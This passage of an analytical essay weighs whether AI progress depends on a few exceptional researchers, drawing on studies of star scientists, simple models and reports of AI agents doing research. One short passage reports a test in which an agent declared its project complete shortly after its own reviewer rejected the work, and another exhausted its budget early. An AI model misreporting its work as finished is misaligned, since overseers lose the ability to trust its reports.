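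Experienced researchers also disagree a lot about which ideas are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. At first their preferences agreed very little. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only the judgements that the researchers called strongly confident. Even then, the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting benchmark's answers on 77% of its 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Capabilities research may be easier to judge, because researchers can settle many arguments by checking whether the loss falls. Still, if experts often can't agree on which of two proposals is better, they may also find it hard to say which colleague has the best taste, and harder still to say by what factor. This is another reason to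 be careful with a survey of eight.

### When star scientists die or lose their posts

Surveys and salaries are weak evidence of how much a field would lose without its best researchers. Better evidence comes from other sciences, because some have suddenly lost leading researchers for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. They compared the scientists' co-authors, before and after the death, with similar researchers whose star collaborator had lived. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Those who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most, while working in the same place as the star made less difference. This suggests that the star had been supplying ideas,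 not just equipment or introductions.

A loss of 5% to 8% is modest for people who had worked with one of the best scientists in their field. But it excludes that scientist's own papers, so the total loss was larger.

Outsiders may make up for some of that loss. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected whole subfields. After a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. A leading researcher can therefore speed up one line of work and hold back others, and counting only the star's own achievements leaves out the second effect.

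The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed behind published about as much whether or not their departments had lost eminent scientists. But in an earlier study of mathematics, *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in the departments that had lost such scientists went on to have worse careers.

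Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to comparing the value of researchers with that of machines, because it covers both the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the later Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Dismissals of star scientists did the most harm. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

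This doesn't show that people matter four times as much as chips, because most scientists of the 1930s needed little equipment by the standards of an AI company, where a researcher without compute can test almost nothing. But companies can buy more chips in months, which resembles Waldinger's finding that departments rebuilt their facilities more easily than their staff.

Some differences between AI companies and universities make the best researchers matter more, and others make them matter less. A professor rarely tells the rest of the department what to work on, but a research leader at an AI company can direct the work of hundreds of people and the use of many thousands of chips. Losing a good leader therefore does more harm than any loss Azoulay or Waldinger measured. A stubborn leader also does more harm, because a favoured idea can use up compute that other ideas need. On the other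 hand, the code, records of past experiments and trained models stay behind when someone leaves. The company may also have somebody equally good, since a few leading companies employ so much of the field's talent.

Departures from AI companies don't reliably show how much the best researchers add, because researchers choose when to leave, often over disagreements about where the company is heading. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and four months later the company released its first reasoning models, which began one of the largest jumps in capability of recent years. But much of that work had started before he left, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have built if he had stayed.

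## Whether understanding would raise dependence on the best researchers

The argument for expecting more dependence on the best researchers starts from the claim that, in search, twice as many people with twice as many machines try about twice as many changes and find about twice as many good ones. Deep explanations are supposed to be different because only researchers above some level of ability can find them, however many others try. If both claims are true, then once progress comes from explanations, it depends on the ability of the very best researchers, and hiring more ordinary ones does little.

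Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper and now works on ways to raise human intelligence, makes a version of this argument. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he asks which kinds of AI research would speed up most if people gained 30 or 50 IQ points. He places capabilities research on a rough spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work in big training runs, with plenty of money and attention. Blue research is blue-sky work that people can do by talking and experimenting on ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen guesses that added intelligence helps more when research is held back by very difficult ideas than when it is held back by money or legwork, so Blue research would gain more directly than Red. Red would still gain indirectly, because money and status attract talented people to it. He wrote the essay to collect reasons why his own work might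 do harm, and he warns that he doesn't fully believe all of them.

Blue research isn't the same as understanding-driven research. Someone who tries forty strange architectures on a home computer is doing Blue research by search.

An earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), argues that difficult ideas should matter more when people get only one attempt at a problem, because they then need theory and foresight that trial and error could otherwise partly replace. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making a very powerful AI safe is such a problem, whereas people who only want to make AI more capable can fail, look at what went wrong and try again. By this reasoning, capabilities research needs brilliance less than many other hard problems do. The largest training runs are a partial exception, since no company can afford many of them.

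He also thinks capabilities research makes good use of people who are only somewhat smart, because they can run many experiments, refine partly working systems, and combine one new training method with many architectures and datasets. In alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, he thinks researchers have to understand each known obstacle before they can tell where to look. He compares alignment to the P versus NP problem. Mathematicians have proved that whole classes of proof strategy can't solve it, and anyone who hasn't learned those results will probably waste time on one of those strategies. Understanding would make capabilities research depend more on the best people if explaining how networks learn is like alignment in this respect, but not if it's more like refining a system that partly works.

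### A threshold and a chain of steps

Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that only people above a threshold can find a certain kind of explanation. If everyone's ability then rises by half a standard deviation, the number of people above the threshold grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\Phi(t-0.5)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

where *t* is the height of the threshold in standard deviations above the mean and Φ(*t*) is the share of people below it. For a population of 100,000:

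| Threshold | People above it at first | People above it after the rise | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 50,000 | 69,100 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 15,900 | 30,900 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 2,280 | 6,680 | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 135 | 621 | 4.6-fold |

Doubling the population instead would double the number of people above any threshold. So for work an average person can do, the extra people are worth more than the extra ability. The extra ability is worth more when the work requires ability above about 1.1 standard deviations from the average, and more than twice as much for work that the fewest people can do.

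This fits Benson-Tilsen's guess, but it also shows a weakness in the claim that more researchers can't replace abler ones. A larger group usually includes more exceptional people. If the threshold for exceptional ability is three standard deviations above the mean, a randomly chosen group of 513 people has an even chance of including at least one person above it. Hiring more researchers fails only if a company can already tell who is below the threshold, or already employs everyone above it.

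Depending on a rare kind of person is also different from depending on one particular person. If the work needed people at least three standard deviations above the mean, a company of 1,000 people picked at random would have one or two of them, and a single resignation could end the work. If the threshold were two standard deviations, the company would have about 23 and would lose about 4% of them if one resigned.

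A sharp threshold is probably unrealistic anyway, since a little more ability presumably makes success a little more likely. Suppose instead that an insight takes *k* correct steps in a row. A researcher who gets each step right with probability *p* gets them all right with probability $p^k$, so someone with a success rate of 0.9 per step beats someone with a rate of 0.8 by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^k = 1.125^k$$

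That is 1.1 for one step, 3.2 for ten steps and 10.5 for twenty. So a modest difference in skill has a large effect on results when the reasoning takes many steps.

More researchers can still make up for less ability here, but it takes many of them. The stronger researcher has about a 12% chance of getting through all twenty steps. If eleven of the weaker researchers work independently, the chance that at least one of them gets through is about the same.

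The advantage also depends on mistakes going unnoticed until the end. If an experiment shows immediately whether each step is right, a researcher who gets one wrong can try it again. The stronger researcher then needs about 22 attempts for the twenty steps and the weaker one needs 25, so the advantage shrinks from 10.5-fold to 1.1-fold.

People who study neural networks can often check their steps in this way. Nanda's team tested its account of modular addition by deleting frequencies from the network, and Kosson's team measured whether a central assumption behind μP held during training. Researchers in agent foundations, who study ideal reasoners, rarely get this kind of correction. So agent foundations may depend more on exceptional people than a theory of training would, even if both count as understanding.

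### Running out of ideas within reach

Extra researchers could also fail to help because they all find the same things. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) treat ideas as apples on a tree. They built the model at METR to compare AI agents with people, but its mathematics can also describe weaker and stronger human researchers, as in the rest of this example.

The best researchers can reach every apple. The others can reach only a share λ of them, and once someone has picked an apple it's gone. If the company spends *x* on each group, and *r* is how fast that group finds apples for the money, the share of apples still on the tree is

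$$\lambda e^{-r_{\text{best}}x_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{other}}x_{\text{other}}} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_{\text{best}}x_{\text{best}}}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both groups pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose that 60% of the apples are low, and that ordinary researchers are so much cheaper that they search three times as fast for the same money. If the company spends everything on one group:

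| Money spent | Apples picked by ordinary researchers | Apples picked by the best researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 39% |
| 1 | 57% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% |
| 4 | 60% | 98% |

On a small budget, the company gets more for its money from ordinary researchers, but they soon pick all the apples on the low branches, and hiring more of them then achieves nothing. With these numbers, the company does best to spend its first 0.37 on ordinary researchers, who pick two-thirds of the apples they can reach, and everything after that on the best ones. By contrast, in the equation that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, doubling the labour always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many of the easy improvements have already been found. Cunningham and Shetty point out that equations of that kind describe the state of a field with a single number, so they treat a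 recipe with many easy improvements left the same as an equally good recipe with only hard ones left.

Understanding would make progress depend more on the best researchers if most of the remaining ideas were hard to find. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that this is already true of pretraining, because testing a change at scale takes a lot of time and money, so people have to think harder before they try one. Better prompts, by contrast, are much easier to find by trial and error.

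The model treats every apple as equally valuable, though, and the history of the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that deep ideas don't always bring the biggest gains. Cunningham and Shetty class as deep both Muon, which cut training time by 21%, and a wiring pattern taken from a 2015 design for image models, which cut it by 8%. A record that combined several known techniques brought a 32% speed-up, and another that used an existing attention tool brought 30%. Muon stood out because it was also useful outside the contest. Developers have since used it in several very large models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A company that counted only Muon's gain in the speedrun would undervalue the person who came up with it.

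### Search already rewards good judgement

The claim that search adds up over people and machines is true when each trial takes little time and computing power. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, each in a training run of about five minutes, and found roughly 20 that helped. Two agents, each with its own GPU, could presumably have tested the same changes in about half the time.

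Large experiments don't work like this. When a company can run only a few at a time, as in Epoch AI's example with ten slots, more researchers of the same kind would choose much the same experiments, so the company gains more from someone who chooses better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, one of whom suggests that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others. If so, judgement is already very valuable because of scarce compute rather than understanding.

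Understanding would therefore increase dependence on the best researchers only if they are further ahead of their colleagues at explaining than they already are at choosing experiments. The survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gap in research taste at 3.25-fold. In the chain model, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the stronger researcher's advantage reaches that level at ten steps. An explanation that needed only five uncheckable steps would give an advantage of 1.8, which would make the field depend on its best people less than it does now. (The two success rates are invented, but some such break-even point exists for any pair.)

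A good explanation could also narrow the gap between the best researchers and the rest by improving everyone's choices. Nobody can do better than one success per trial, so a team that needs 200 trials for each success could in principle become 200 times as productive by hiring someone with perfect judgement. If an explanation has already cut the number to 10, hiring that person could make the team at most 10 times as productive.

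### Who finds explanations

Some evidence suggests that ability matters a great deal in work that consists mostly of explaining. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) tracked people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers, and found that those who excelled were especially capable of advancing the frontier of knowledge later on. Mathematics is a useful comparison because mathematicians can't buy more experiments to make up for a lack of ideas. But a strong relation between early talent and later achievement isn't evidence that people below some level of talent contribute nothing. Opportunity mattered too. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. A field that depends on rare ability could therefore get more of it by looking for talented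 people in more places.

Evidence from the First World War, which cut many scientists off from foreign research, supports the claim that many lesser contributions can't replace the best ones. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. The first group then published less in leading journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, so the rest of the literature didn't make up for losing the best papers. But the study measures the quality of papers and doesn't show whether a few exceptional people wrote the best ones alone or many people contributed to them.

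Explanations of deep learning have mostly built on earlier work. Researchers developed the account of the edge of stability in stages over about four years, and Muon combined earlier work on the spectral norm with Jordan's experience in a contest. At each stage, researchers could start from something that others had already checked, which in the chain model amounts to dividing a long chain into short ones.

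Several people often reach the same explanation at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and Darwin and Wallace with natural selection. When a rival is a year behind, losing the first discoverer delays the field by only a year. This is good evidence that a field doesn't depend on any one person. It is weaker evidence that a field doesn't depend on a small group, because Leibniz was also an exceptional mathematician. A field that could progress without Newton could still stall if it lost everyone of his ability.

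### Finding an explanation and using it

Someone who has found an explanation can teach it to people who couldn't have found it. Yang and Hu needed the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to derive μP, but an engineer can apply it with a table of learning rates. The scientists in Iaria and colleagues' study are another example, since their output suffered because they had been making good use of other people's best work.

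The apple-picking model leaves this out, though Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in reality each human discovery creates new openings for agents. Discoveries presumably create openings for human colleagues too. In the example above, ordinary researchers could reach only 60% of the apples and had picked them all. If an explanation from one of the best researchers lets them reach 80%, they can pick another fifth of the tree's apples, and hiring more of them is worthwhile again.

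Understanding could make the field depend more on the best people for discovery and less on them for everyday improvements. Which effect is larger depends on how long an explanation stays useful. Suppose a theorist worked out how to calculate scaling exponents from a network's design. If the result held for every architecture people tried over the next ten years, most of the work in those years would be routine enough for competent engineers. If it failed whenever the architecture changed, a company would need the theorist again after each change.

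Teaching also has limits. An engineer who copies a table of learning rates may not notice when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. A team that understands the theory more deeply is more likely to know what to measure, as Kosson's was. Companies can also keep an explanation secret, so that it spreads among their own staff but not to the rest of the field. A company that writes down what its best theorist knows becomes less dependent on that person, but rivals without the document still have a strong reason to hire the theorist.

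### How much a researcher has to know first

As explanations accumulate, each generation has more to learn before it can add to them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) argues that people respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, and that narrow specialists have to work in teams. In American patent records, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. Inventors' age at first invention also rose, by about eight months per decade. He measured the knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those had cited, and so on. In fields with more knowledge behind each patent, inventors worked in larger teams and switched fields less.

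If AI research went the same way, a growing body of theory would favour well-organised teams over lone geniuses. But specialisation can spread the work over more people and still leave a company dependent on each of them, as one of Jones's own examples shows. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

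The evidence is thinner for AI. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at about 5,200 papers from 12 long-running AI journals and conferences between 1983 and 2023, along with about 1,400 prominent preprints. The numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, which Harrison took as good evidence that researchers need more background knowledge than they used to. In the discussion of the post, Aaron Scher objected that students now have to publish more papers, which they can do by collaborating more, and that citation habits have changed. Harrison conceded that the original wording had been too strong. The trend also covers decades in which the field mostly worked by search, so it can't show what understanding in particular would do.

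A successful theory might even make the field easier to learn, as the spectral norm argument made the rules of μP easier to understand. If learning mechanics succeeds in the same way, newcomers could skip years of learning folklore about which settings work, and more people could contribute.

### When experiments are still the limit

Even a brilliant explanation has to be tested, which may take a lot of compute. In March 2024, Forethought asked its five researchers to imagine that a company had 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original, while compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate. The company would then have 900 times as much mental work from people of the same ability. The researchers were very unsure, but they estimated that AI would progress about 2 to 20 times as fast. Greenblatt's equation would give a factor of about 42.

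Most of the five said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments. Another pointed out that some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, helps GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Even a theorist who had correctly predicted its benefits would have needed a large model to prove them.

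The researchers said 900 times the labour made so little difference because compute was short. A shortage of compute holds back talented people as well, so these answers are not good evidence that numbers can't replace talent. The researchers also estimated how much the experimental part of a project would speed up if people had more time to design better experiments, and their answers ranged from 10% to fivefold. One of them called choosing experiments a crucial skill, but said that many people already excel at it and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. If that researcher is right, the best people are already close to that limit.

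Understanding would ease the shortage of chips to the extent that it reduces the number of trials. A company that needs 10 trials for each success instead of 200 can get 20 times as many successes from the same chips, as long as someone keeps supplying good explanations. The supply of explanations might then limit progress more than the supply of chips does. This is the most plausible way for the best researchers to become more important. It requires good explanations to be rare and to reduce the need for large experiments. μP, for example, reduces the number of trials on large models, but the full training run still takes as much compute as before.

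### Byrnes's small team

In the extreme case, a few people find something so powerful that they hardly need compute. Steven Byrnes expects this to happen. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that can.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same design, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with such brains learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which early humans needed. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He guesses that an AI built on it could train on about one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. He thinks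 that once such an algorithm was clearly promising, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

The 30 person-years cover only the last part of the research. Byrnes says that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm without finding it, and that most of the work is getting it to do anything useful.

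Byrnes thinks the answer could be simple even though nobody has found it yet, because many proofs look elegant afterwards but took a lot of work to discover. He points out that in 2025 nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where researchers were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework.

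The history of language models gives Byrnes some further support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes an old disagreement about machine learning. On one view, people who try something new get close to the best possible efficiency quite quickly, and only a change of approach brings another large gain. On the other, many improvements always remain, which together are worth a lot and take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the record of language models favours the first view, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. Gundlach and colleagues did attribute most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023 to the transformer alone. But the transformer is a poor example of a few people seeing further than everyone else, since its inventors didn't foresee how much its advantage would grow with compute.

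In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a new approach to be weak and inefficient at first. He thinks a laboratory with a huge cluster could make that early version useful more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that an approach with a simple core would take little work to develop. Someone could explain the core of today's language models in about 30 pages, he says, yet it took many years of research to get this far. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander writes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up. He argues that companies now have the compute, so any of them willing to bet on a new approach could quickly train very large models with it. If Greenblatt and Alexander are right, a few people might make the discovery, but the companies with the most chips would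 get most of the benefit.

In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter observes that several other architectures have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the limit might lie in the approach those architectures share. Greenblatt adds a rough estimate that a training run with as much calculation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then afford to look for a new approach. They would be competing with the well-funded researchers described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, who are looking for AI systems that can learn from a small amount of experience, as people do.

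Byrnes's scenario would make headcount and chips matter much less. Whether it would also make exceptional ability matter more depends on why people have failed to find the algorithm so far. A few exceptional people will probably find it if it takes twenty steps of reasoning that nobody can check along the way. But if it takes one odd idea that hardly anyone has thought to test, experiments that need little compute give thousands of ordinary researchers a chance, and the one who succeeds may simply be lucky. Byrnes thinks that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups and individuals could use it, so the few who found it would soon stop being special. He also assumed that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine, but agents like Karpathy's already find improvements on their own, though mostly shallow ones.

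Understanding would make progress depend more on the best researchers if three conditions held. Finding explanations would have to take long chains of reasoning that experiments couldn't check until the end. The explanations would have to save so many large experiments that chips stopped being the main limit. They would also have to go out of date quickly or be hard to teach, because otherwise ordinary researchers would soon do most of the work with them. Deep learning theory doesn't fit this description well so far. Its researchers can check many of their steps, they build on one another's results, and their most useful product is a set of rules any competent engineer can apply. Greater dependence on the best researchers is more plausible for a rare change of approach, such as the one Byrnes expects, than for the steady improvement of companies' existing systems.

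## What changes when AI systems do the research

Both claims assume that people do the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. The consequences depend on which parts they do. It takes different abilities to run an experiment that someone has already designed, to choose which experiments get computing power, and to explain why a network behaves as it does. Today's AI systems are much better at running experiments than at the other two.

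### Running experiments

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

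A success rate of 46% doesn't save 46% of a researcher's time, because somebody has to check the work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that tasks which look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, briefing an agent and checking its output takes one, and the researcher starts from scratch if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate the expected time is

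$$1 + 0.54 \times 3 \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

which saves 13%. At 79% the saving is 46%, and at 25% the researcher would have been quicker alone.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. In the equation that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, losing 30% of compute slows progress by a factor of 1.17, and losing 40% of labour slows it by 1.32. The staff's answers therefore imply that the agents speed up their teams by roughly a fifth to a third.

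Anthropic staff report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express, those who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The same equation would predict nearly fourfold progress from a 12-fold increase in labour, but METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has only about doubled. Either staff overestimate their gains, or much of the time they save is on work that was not limiting the company's progress.

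Agents seem to replace ordinary labour first. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024 (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). OpenAI did not ask whether they would also prefer the model to the colleague with the best ideas.

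When agents speed up part of a project, the work they can't do takes up a larger share of the time. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose that running experiments takes 70% of a project, and choosing experiments and explaining the results take 30%. If agents run the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 37% of its former time, and choosing and explaining take up 81% of that. Even infinitely fast agents would speed the project up only 3.3-fold. So as long as people do most of the choosing and explaining, automation makes progress depend more on those who do it well.

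### Choosing between ideas

Baig and colleagues built their TASTE benchmark to test whether AI models can take over some of the choosing. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's answers on 60% of the 92 pairs of safety proposals, compared with about 77% for an experienced researcher. The weakest model did no better than guessing. With so few pairs, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 could be close to guessing or most of the way to an experienced researcher's score.

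The test may also have understated how well both people and Fable 5 can do. A reader commenting on the post by Baig and colleagues calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning text and apparently couldn't search the web. A company deciding how to use a month of chip time would give either the people or the model more time.

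*TastyBench* uses papers instead of proposals. It asks models to predict which papers will gain citations fastest, and measures this as

$$V(t) = \frac{dC}{dt}$$

where *C* is the number of citations a paper has collected by time *t*. The result is the title of one version of the post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. A commenter there wanted to know whether a human researcher could score well on this measure, and suggested a different test. Take a model whose training ended just after researchers published a certain defence against attacks on AI systems, ask it how to break the defence, and compare its answer with the attack that later worked.

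That would fix a weakness that TASTE and TastyBench share with a larger benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,099 machine learning proposals taken from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' scores. All three reward a model for agreeing with people, whether through their preferences, citations or reviews. A model with better taste than the experts would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong, so these benchmarks can show that a model falls short of people but could hardly show that it had overtaken them.

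Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that the gap is closing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Infobae, one of them credited the Codex agent with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every central idea they named. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* quotes a pretraining researcher who still claims to know better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure this will last.

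Agents have also shown poor judgement about when to stop. R&D World describes a test in which agents did AI research under a budget and a deadline. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. Another spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it couldn't use. Both could check their remaining money and time at any moment.

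### What AI mathematics shows about explanation

No established benchmark measures how well AI systems explain neural networks. Mathematics is the closest field in which AI systems have recently done a lot of work that used to require exceptional people. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) went through several well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI that year.

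One was the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns a function *F* that turns a list of *n* numbers into another list of *n* numbers using only polynomials. If *J* is the matrix of *F*'s partial derivatives, the conjecture was that

$$\det J = \text{a non-zero constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \text{ has a polynomial inverse}$$

Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can check it by calculation alone, by differentiating the polynomials and confirming that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse.

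The other two solutions were also negative. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered "no" to a question about sieves, a technique from number theory, and OpenAI's Astra constructed a group (an abstract system of symmetries) that finite permutations can't approximate. A counterexample refutes a general belief but often doesn't provide a better one. Three problems are a small sample, though. METR also found that AI-credited solutions to the many problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left open surged in 2026.

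These results count against the idea that finding explanations will always take exceptional people. That idea was strongest for long chains of reasoning that nobody can check along the way, and finding a difficult proof takes the same kind of reasoning. In the earlier example of a twenty-step insight, a researcher who got each step right 90% of the time had a 12% chance of finishing. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would have an 82% chance, and if it failed, it could try again overnight.

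However, a mathematician usually gives the AI system a precise statement to prove or refute, and a program can check the answer. Someone explaining neural networks has to find the right statement first. For instance, nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would explain why sharpness rises during realistic training, because nobody knows which features of the network and the data it should mention. METR points out in the same note that people can't judge most scientific work by a single number, and that when they can, checking usually takes little effort.

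Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao's observation that the AI tools he had seen in mathematics by early 2026 either solved a problem outright or failed. They were bad at making partial progress and at identifying intermediate results for others to work on. People have explained deep learning mostly through such partial progress. But Tao was speaking before the largest results of 2026, so this weakness may already be smaller.

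A company could make explanations of neural networks easier to check by testing their predictions. Each candidate explanation would have to state in advance whether each of ten untried changes to a training recipe will raise or lower the loss. The company would run the ten trials once and use the results to score every candidate. But an explanation that amounts to coin flips gets all ten right with probability

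$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

so if agents wrote 1,000 worthless explanations, about one would get a perfect score. A person who proposes two theories a year hardly has this problem. A company with thousands of agents would need a fresh set of trials to test the winners, and the more theories the agents wrote, the more trials it would need.

### If agents make search cheap

Agents could try so many ideas that companies stop needing to explain why some of them work. There are some signs of this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude Opus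 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

How much this reduces the value of understanding depends on what a trial costs. Suppose that one trial uses $600 of chip time and $1,000 of a researcher's time, and that an agent can do the researcher's part for $100. The price of one successful change is then:

| Who runs the trials | 200 trials per success | 10 trials per success |
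|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $320,000 | $16,000 |
| Agent | $140,000 | $7,000 |

AI agents weaken the financial case for understanding when experiments are small, but barely affect it when they are large. In a small experiment, an explanation that cuts the number of trials from 200 to 10 saves $304,000 without agents and $133,000 with them. If finding the explanation cost $200,000, a company with agents would do better to run all 200 trials. But if each trial used $1 million of chip time, agents would cut the total cost by less than 0.1%, while the explanation would still cut it by 95%.

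Agents also compete with one another for chips. When every researcher runs several at once, chip time becomes scarcer relative to labour, and saving it is worth more. OpenAI says compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, since its view of the limits had changed several times as it received more information, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

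Automated search may run out of improvements to find. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a month of professional work would before stalling, though elsewhere in the same note they put it at a week. Running the agent again does not yield a second month's worth of progress, because it has already found the improvements it can. They therefore expect each new generation of models to bring a burst of progress that quickly fades. A stronger model could then restart progress, or a person could find a deeper improvement.

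The improvements agents had found by then were mostly small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one change replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two chip operations, for about 0.9%. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes that together made training about 11% faster. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and at least one was a different random seed. The seed only determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters, so a gain from changing it is probably luck that wouldn't carry over to another model. An agent that runs 700 trials and keeps whatever scores best will keep some changes that scored well by luck.

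Google's AlphaEvolve agent found a more valuable improvement. It sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. That saves a lot of money at Google's scale, although it came from rearranging a calculation rather than from learning anything about how networks train.

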